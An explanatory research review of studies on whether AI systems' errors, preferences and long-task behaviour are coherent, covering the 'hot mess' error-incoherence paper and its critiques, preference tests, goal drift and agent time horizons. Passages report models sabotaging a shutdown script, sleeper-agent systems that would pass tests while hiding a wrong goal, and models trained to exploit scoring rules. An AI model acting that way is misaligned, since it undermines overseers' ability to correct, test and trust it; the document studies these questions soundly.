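The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, most of them among the leading reasoning models of summer 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also attempted the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and answered questions about their own attitudes, for example to being switched off. Every question or task had at least 30 attempts. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three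 attempts for each set, so the variance reflects changes to the prompt as well as chance.

When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every kind of task and every leading model. On the software problems, it rose with the number of actions the models took. The researchers also asked the questions about attitudes without answer options. With no correct answer to measure bias against, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far the replies spread out. With a few exceptions, the spread grew as the models reasoned longer.

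Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning because variance grew faster than bias over the whole set of questions. The pass/fail arithmetic alone would have made it fall, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, and on a single test lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence.

A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* nevertheless called the finding trivial. The commenter argued that harder tasks produce more mistakes, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise unless deliberate misbehaviour rises too. This assumes that mistakes always vary between attempts. But a student who has memorised the wrong formula makes the same mistake in every exam, and harder questions could expose more such misconceptions, so the opposite result was possible. The student's error is consistent but comes from ignorance, as most consistent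 errors about chemistry probably do, so bias is a poor sign of a wrong goal.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. Splitting the software attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

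*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* doubts that this settles the matter. On many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be built for any of them. The questions themselves would then make answers from long attempts vary more, whoever was answering. This is a good reason not to conclude that longer reasoning makes models less coherent. The correlation between length and variation could still help predict whether long attempts will fail unpredictably, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

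Nobody has shown what causes the scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* guesses that models mostly lose track of information that appeared early in a long text, and proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the model decides. If the failure disappears, lost information was the cause. Some of the remaining failures should disappear if the experimenter prompts the model to look for more information first. The post attributes any failures still left to the model's values and expects them to be few, but it reports no results.

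### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing Qwen3 models on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate. They had lower error-incoherence on the questions with the shortest reasoning but higher error-incoherence on those with the longest, because consistent errors there fell faster with size than scattered ones. Qwen3 showed the same pattern on GPQA. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but not in the Llama 3 models on MMLU.

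The measure would rise in this way if models merely became more accurate. Graham and colleagues show that, over a set of questions, KL error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, a small model might always give the same wrong answer to 50 of 100 questions and answer each of the other 50 correctly 80% of the time. In one round of all 100 questions, it would on average depart from its usual answer on 10 and be wrong on 60, a ratio of 0.17. A large model that answers each of the 100 correctly 95% of the time would on average depart from its usual answer on 5 and be wrong on the same 5, a ratio of 1. The large model changes its answer half as often, but its incoherence score is six times as high.

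They then reanalysed the original data with four other measures: how spread out the answers are, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

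These measures are also affected by accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time must agree with itself in at least 90% of pairs of attempts, so improving accuracy will tend to reduce disagreement whatever happens to the model's aims. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to study what the errors look like separately from how many there are. A better test would take only the wrong attempts at each question and measure how often they agree. The data on the published measures don't establish that larger models become less coherent, and they show little about whether larger models become more coherent.

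### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

The test closest to goal pursuit used small models that Hägele and colleagues trained themselves. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a smooth bowl in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The steepest curvature was 50 times the gentlest, so a wrong step could matter much more in one direction than in another. The program produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict its next step. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points.

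Larger models stayed close to the correct path for longer. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, and Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. Some of the smaller models got stuck partway, which limited their variance. The models always chose their most likely prediction, so a second run from the same starting point would have been identical. The variance therefore presumably comes from differences between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeated attempts at one task.

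RobertM objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue something else, and so provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the same thread, replied that bias falling faster than variance is some evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong is an open question. The evidence seems weak, because every training example led towards the correct point and the models had no rival goal to learn. The experiment does show that a model trained on perfect examples can learn to move in roughly the right direction long before it can do so consistently.

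Hägele and colleagues recognise this limit. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believed the second part was negligible in their tasks. But they expect this second part to dominate the errors of very capable models when developers specify the objective badly, because better training reduces the other kinds of error but not this one.

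### Longer budgets and averaged answers

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which is how much a model should think before it answers. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues found that larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the result about longer attempts, which compared attempts under a single budget and found that those that happened to run long scattered more. A larger budget changes all the attempts, perhaps by giving the model more room to notice a mistake and go back. Naturally long attempts were associated with an increase in scatter much larger than the reduction from bigger budgets.

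One experiment used the number of times the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning as a sign of self-correction. This count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with more error-incoherence. These results don't support the idea that self-correction makes errors more consistent.

Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, had a clearer effect. If attempts are independent, the average of E attempts has the same bias as one attempt but 1/E of the variance. Suppose the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, so error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 0.5. With thirty attempts, the variance is 0.01 and error-incoherence is 0.09. To test this, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance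 fell in proportion to 1/E, as expected.

Averaging removes only the scatter, so a consistent preference for the wrong outcome would survive it. Developers can still remove a good deal of incoherence this way, by running more attempts instead of training a new model. Hägele and colleagues consider this impractical for a system that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged. The system could still vote on what to do before each step, if the options are clear enough to count the votes.

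### The critique and the replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, published on 4 February 2026, RobertM called the paper's account of model size selective. RobertM wrote that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest, and the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. RobertM had first claimed that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but softened the claim after Johnston pointed out that comparisons between Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's smaller models went in both directions.

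One of the paper's authors answered that two of its three settings show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two are the toy optimiser and Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which recorded people's impressions rather than errors. The evidence for language models was mixed, and the authors' revised blog post also calls the relationship "inconsistent".

RobertM also asked whether anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which has almost the highest possible error-incoherence. The author thought this would be a much better position, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would be unlikely to stay the same between copies or over time. RobertM complained that the definition makes a rock extremely coherent, and the author replied that a rock has no score until someone gives it an objective. Johnston considered such objects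 irrelevant to a paper about highly capable systems.

The answer about tiny errors works only if the tests would have revealed a wrong goal. RobertM complained that the paper mostly ignores deceptive systems, such as the sleeper agents Alexander described. The author replied that such a system fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. This is true of what the system eventually does, but during testing it would give the answers the testers wanted, and the only errors left to measure would be unintentional mistakes. If it answered 99% of questions correctly and made random errors on the rest, its error-incoherence would be close to 1. RobertM is right that it would look incoherent but friendly during testing.

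Another commenter noted that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A good security guard varies the route each night because a predictable guard is easy to avoid, but a measure that compared each route with the average would treat this variation as noise. The objection matters little for the paper's tasks, where the model gains nothing by varying its answer to a science question. It would matter much more if researchers applied the measure to games, negotiations or computer security, where a dangerous system might also be unpredictable on purpose.

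In the thread, the authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and conceded that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. One of them later apologised for the blog post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it. The revision replaces the claim that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. It adds that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

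Hägele and colleagues also changed the paper. In the abstract listed by ICLR, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised abstract, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In both versions, they predict that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

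### Whether a wrong goal would produce consistent errors

Johnston gave a better argument for that prediction than the paper does. Many people who expect catastrophe think that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. Training would then produce a system that is very good at achieving outcomes in general but only loosely tied to the outcome its developers wanted. Its errors should be consistent, because it can pursue its own goal effectively and has no reason to act at random unless randomness serves that goal.

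He also considered a system that is competent but picks a new goal at random each time. He thought this would be unstable, because a system that loses track of its goal between runs is also liable to lose track of it within a run, and would flail despite its abilities. He cited a real case of consistent failure, in which an agent in a platform game had learned to move right instead of collecting a coin. If capabilities don't carry over better than alignment, a system in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be confused than to pursue the wrong goal competently, and its errors could be almost random. High variance with low bias is therefore evidence for the second picture.

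The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the experiments provide very little evidence for it. They would need to include situations where a system with the wrong goal acts differently from one with the right goal. An agent that wants coins and one that wants to move right behave alike until somebody moves the coin, and an AI that secretly wanted power would still have good reason to answer a physics question correctly. Suppose someone thinks AI systems are equally likely to be prone to confusion or competent but misaligned, and expects scattered errors on such questions with a probability of 80% in the first case and 60% in the second. Seeing scattered errors should raise their confidence in the first case only from 50% to 57%. Johnston himself suggested that a well-calibrated account would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion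 than to scheming.

The author who replied to RobertM put more trust in such trends. A model's total error has often fallen predictably with size, from toy systems up to the largest models, and the author expected the parts of the error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But even if the trends in accuracy and KL error-incoherence both continue, they may not show whether the remaining errors serve a goal.

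### Newer models

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the old data and also tested newer models with a different method. They argue that even a perfectly coherent agent may give varied answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent doesn't care which answer it gives. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

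They therefore wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together, and the measure of incoherence was the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If one contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20.

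Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves the models are coherent, because they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse. They also acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question matches what developers train models to say, which may favour these models.

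The study doesn't test the finding that errors scatter more over longer attempts, because the models answered single questions without tools, and Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of the models that had it. The main evidence for that finding still comes from the models of summer 2025.

Models given extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, because training a model to write insecure code, for example, can also make it express hostile aims on unrelated subjects. The insecure-code model scored 0.89 and gave five incompatible kinds of answer in 20 attempts when asked who it was. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler. It was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they were themselves, which suggests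 it had learned to bring up Hitler more than to adopt his persona.

Some of this incoherence may be due to loss of ability. The insecure-code model and one trained to exploit scoring rules were the least coherent, and they also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. But others contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. In two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored coherence to its original level. Narrow training therefore seems to have caused much of the incoherence, and a misaligned system trained on a wide range of tasks might contradict itself far less.

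## What preference tests and long tasks show about AI agents

A model could answer a repeated question the same way every time and still have no goals. Other experiments come closer to measuring goals, and they use different senses of coherence. Preference tests measure how consistent a model's preferences are. Tests of goal-directedness measure how much of its skill a model applies to an assigned goal. This resembles the fraction of its capability that Sohl-Dickstein thought an organisation applies coherently. Long tasks measure persistence, which requires absolute coherence.

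### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about the same pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

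Models don't always make the same choice, so the researchers described the value of each outcome with a bell curve that has a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted these values to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. If the predictions are accurate, the choices fit one ranking apart from some noise.

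The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. These models also had fewer cycles of preference, like the one with apples, pears and quinces. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular.

More capable models also gave gambles values closer to the average value of their possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. These results suggest that preferences become more consistent as capability grows, at least in answers to short questions.

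In their most widely noticed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had helped to produce such rankings, so they asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included it.

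This result shows that forcing a choice can turn indifference, or a slight leaning, into an apparent ranking. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has incoherent preferences, because choosing "No preference" every time is consistent. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so they did not directly test whether the model would sacrifice ten lives for one.

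Their other experiments are stronger evidence against stable preferences. They gave five models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. The models also compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Their ratings changed when the researchers asked for reasons first, and when they told the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently within one format but rank them differently in another.

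### Newer preference tests

Models can state a preference without acting on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. In another, they chose between professional tasks from different industries and began work on the one they picked. In the question experiment, models with higher general capability tended to have fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A (correlation −0.67).

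Part of this trend arises because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Since the experimenters put the options in random order, a model that always picked the first one would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples, as would a model choosing at random. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest tendency to do this, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the remaining trend was no longer statistically significant on a measure that uses only the models' ranks. For the professional tasks, the correlation after similar filtering was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

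Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. But a model that stops favouring the first option may not have become any better at pursuing a goal.

The same study found preferences that developers have no obvious reason to want. Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The finding lends some support to Soares's claim that systems pick up aims in training that nobody chose, although the researchers had no access to the base models and could not tell where the preferences came from. A preference for avoiding tedious work is also very different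 from a plan that lasts beyond the task.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and built a "ladder" of seven versions of each. To give an invented example, a ladder about free speech might start with a country where people may criticise only local officials and end with one where they may criticise anybody. The models compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Against the same unrelated statement, a model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

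On average, the models met this condition in 59.5% of cases. When they compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. They could therefore usually identify the better version, but their choices in other comparisons did not always reflect that judgement. Within the GPT-5.4 family, letting a model reason before answering helped more consistently than using a larger model.

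| Model | Cases in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single dip on the ladder counts as a failure, even if the model changed its answer only once in 20 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, while the base version of GLM-4.5 passed in only 10.1% of cases. Yet a steadily rising line fitted the GLM-4.5 choices slightly better than the Opus ones. A model can also pass by giving answers that don't depend on the ladder, because a constant win rate has no dips. The average win rates of Opus 4.6 were notably flat. These weaknesses make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning.

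*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that varied answers to the same question are not necessarily a sign of incoherence, since a chooser with a fixed ranking may sometimes make a mistake in applying it. Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption. If a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, then under the usual kind of noise it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Every model violated this rule on every dataset by more than such noise could explain.

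Using several rankings could produce this result. Someone might judge politicians by their economic policy in some comparisons and by their honesty in others, and end up with circular preferences without choosing at random. Cycles can still be rare. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested models on financial choices and scored how free their preferences were from cycles. The scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. The models did worse on the rule that the choice between two options should not depend on what else is available.

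A model's preferences may also depend on what it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The broad order of their preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model values one life in one region as much as two in another, a change of that size would raise the two to about five or lower it to about 0.8.

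When the choices concerned countries, the writing task affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B the least. This suggests that greater capability does not always bring more stable preferences. However, some of the sensitivity may be a skill, since writing a video script in a user's voice, like ghostwriting, can call for expressing views that such a speaker might hold.

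### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Even a perfectly consistent ranking need not guide what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models with the method from *Utility Engineering*. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked near the bottom.

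If the rankings worked like human motives, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they preferred. Other models, judging the results without knowing what the sponsor had offered, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since work produced after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work from an ordinary prompt. The sponsor's offer also had some effect, because the models produced worse work when the prize would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no cause.

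A model might think that its essay is unlikely to affect what a sponsor does, or might already be doing roughly what it does for any user who doesn't ask for more. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can have a consistent ranking without pursuing what ranks highest. Shah likewise argued that consistency does not imply caring about anything. The open questions in *Utility Engineering*, such as which painting to save, don't show whether a model pursues what it ranks highest, because answering them only requires stating another choice.

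### How much of its skill a model applies

A low score on a task may mean that a model lacks the skill or that it has the skill and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study whose authors include Shah, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result).

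In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contains random error, so it should measure every block several times and average the results. For a block 8 cm tall, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 cm.

Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model using all its skill would build one of 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. Another model that measures blocks badly might be capable of only 16.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1 even though they are shorter, because the score compares a model's towers with what its own skill allows.

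To estimate how well each model would do if it fully used its skill, the researchers first had it find the height of one block, an easier task, and recorded its errors. A computer simulation then added errors of the same size to the true heights of all the blocks and picked the two that seemed tallest. The average height of these pairs over many simulations shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only job.

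Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They took fewer measurements when measuring was just one part of building a tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts encouraging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, including one in which 20% of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. This suggests the measure captures a fairly general tendency.

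The calculation assumes that a model able to do each part of a task separately can also do them together. But combining skills may be a separate skill that the model lacks, so a low goal-directedness score may partly reflect low capability. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented replies from the environment. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how goal-directed the agents of late 2026 are.

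Low goal-directedness is ambiguous evidence about safety. A model may neglect its task because nothing in it sustains the effort, or because it is pursuing another aim. The poor essays that Zhou and Ackerman received for harmful causes seem to reflect holding back for a reason. A system that secretly opposed its owner could also score badly on the owner's task while using all its skill to pursue its own goal.

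*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that failure may only show a lack of ability. It reports that changing an agent's surroundings without changing the task's difficulty had little effect on performance. The agent also coped with intermediate goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent that pursues the right goal until something similar appears has a less stable goal than its ordinary success rate would suggest.

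Tests of goal drift measure whether an agent departs from its original goal over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent trades two groups of stocks, one that fits the goal it received at the start and one that fits a competing goal. The agent drifts through action if it buys stocks from the wrong group or saves money it should be investing. Some versions of the test first give the agent a temporary goal that requires stocks from the competing group. If it doesn't sell these once the temporary goal is complete, it drifts through inaction.

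Suppose an agent manages a fund whose goal is to support clean energy, but it has to raise cash by trading oil shares for a month. If it keeps all the oil shares afterwards, the temporary goal is still affecting the fund, even if the agent now buys only clean-energy shares. Of all these tests, this one is closest to measuring coherence in the general sense, because it checks whether actions over a long period serve the same goal. But people assigned the goals, so an agent that never drifts might simply be very obedient.

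### How long agents can keep going

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tried to measure persistence separately from the difficulty of the work. Its agents run a simulated vending machine business for a long time, but each job is simple. The paper cites a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the ability AI workers lacked was staying coherent over long tasks.

The agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Because each job was easy, this is better evidence of a problem with persistence than failure on a hard engineering project would be. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, extends the simulation to a year, and in another version several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger simulation of the same business, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent might earn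 more, for example, because it remembers its orders for longer or because it sets better prices on the first day.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures persistence across tasks of different lengths. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. The agent may work much faster.

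METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview had therefore reached the limit of the test, and how far its horizon extends beyond 16 hours is unknown.

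A 50% chance of success is too low for most work. How much shorter the horizon becomes at 80% depends on how failures are spread over tasks. The simplest model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying at every moment. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

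S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Ord's explanation was that longer tasks have more steps, any of which can end the attempt.

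The ratio between the horizons depends on the shape of the curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates METR's kind of curve with a slope that would put the 80% horizon at about 18% of the 50% horizon, or just under three hours in the same example. The gap between the horizons shows how reliable an agent is over the whole collection of tasks, but not whether it tends to lose its way as a particular task goes on.

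### Whether failures become rarer during a task

Ord later changed his mind. According to Zhao, analyses published in 2026 found that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. An agent that has worked for ten hours without failing would then be less likely to fail in its eleventh hour than it was in its first. This could mean that agents work more consistently as they get further into a task.

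Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
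|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 13% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |

Across all the tasks, the agent seems to fail in 29% of attempts in the first hour, 23% of the remaining attempts in the second, 18% in the third and 14% in the fourth. The failure rate falls because most of the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones, where the agent's failure rate was low from the beginning, and not because the agent gets steadier.

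Running each task twice can help separate these explanations. On one-hour tasks in the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 84% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, or 55% overall. This is the same as its chance of completing a two-hour task once. Zhao proves that the two chances are equal whenever the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If failures become rarer during a task, two successes in a row should be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If they become more common, the matching task should be less than twice as long.

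METR ran many tasks several times, so Zhao could try this on its data. The results did not clearly show failures becoming rarer during a task for any of the models. For the five leading models in an older release of the data, they suggested that failures became more common. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Zhao also cites a comparison by other researchers that used the chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the failure rate were constant, the ordinary 50% horizon would be four times as long as the 50% horizon for four successes, but it was only about 2.4 times as long.

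Agents may really get worse as they go on, as the vending machine operators often did. But the same pattern would appear if human working time were a poor measure of difficulty for an AI agent, and most tasks were either well within its ability or far beyond it. Repeated attempts at a task would then nearly always end the same way. In METR's data, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao concludes that only experiments using the same task at several lengths can distinguish between the two explanations.

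### Coherence or fewer errors

An agent with a longer time horizon can combine more actions to finish one task. That is almost by definition an increase in absolute coherence, however the agent achieves it. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has more consistent preferences, wastes less effort, or keeps to a goal better.

Fewer errors per step could produce the whole increase, even if the agent became no better at noticing that it has gone off course. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining its task at each step, and no chance of recovery, has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps. If the error rate falls to a sixteenth of that, the agent has a 50% chance of getting through about 1,100 steps, which is the same proportional increase as from one hour to 16.

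Better recovery from mistakes could also lengthen an agent's time horizon. One agent might make a mistake on 10% of steps and repair 99 out of every 100 mistakes, while another makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Both have a 0.1% chance of ruining the task at each step, so their time horizons are equal. The agent that repairs its mistakes is much closer to what Soares meant by wanting, because it returns to its target after a setback, whereas the other may only be following a routine that seldom fails.

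The high agreement between repeated runs suggests that time horizons depend heavily on which tasks an agent can do at all. If agents mostly failed because they lost track of their goal at random moments, more tasks should succeed on one run and fail on the next. This evidence is weak, since some tasks might confuse an agent in the same way every time. It also covers only whether a task succeeded, while Hägele and colleagues found that the errors themselves varied more when models took more steps.

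The growth in time horizons is therefore strong evidence that agents can sustain longer work, but much weaker evidence that they have steadier goals. An experimenter could measure recovery from mistakes directly by planting the same mistake early in some runs and late in others, then checking whether the agent notices it and returns to the original task.

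## Why incoherence usually limits the harm a system can do

A system that babbles seems harmless for several possible reasons. Its actions may undo one another, it may be unable to finish anything that takes many steps, it may put up no lasting resistance when people try to stop it, and its faults may be easy to spot. These protections fail under different conditions, so a system can lose one and keep the rest. Finishing a long project takes absolute coherence, while whether the other three protections hold depends on coherence in the general sense.

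### Actions that cancel out

Someone who takes 10,000 one-metre steps east ends up 10,000 metres away. If a coin toss decides whether each step goes east or west, the typical distance is only about 100 metres. To see why, count a step east as +1 and a step west as −1, and call the steps s₁ to sₙ. The squared distance from the start is

(s₁ + … + sₙ)² = n + Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different steps. Two independent steps go the same way as often as they go opposite ways, so this sum averages out to zero. The average squared distance is therefore n and the typical distance is √n, which is 100 when n is 10,000.

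Similarly, a program that buys and sells shares at random will rarely build up a large stake in any one company, whereas one that uses every trade to buy shares in the same company may end up controlling it. The gap widens with time. After a million steps, a walker who always goes in the same direction is typically about 1,000 times further from the start than one who tosses a coin to choose each step.

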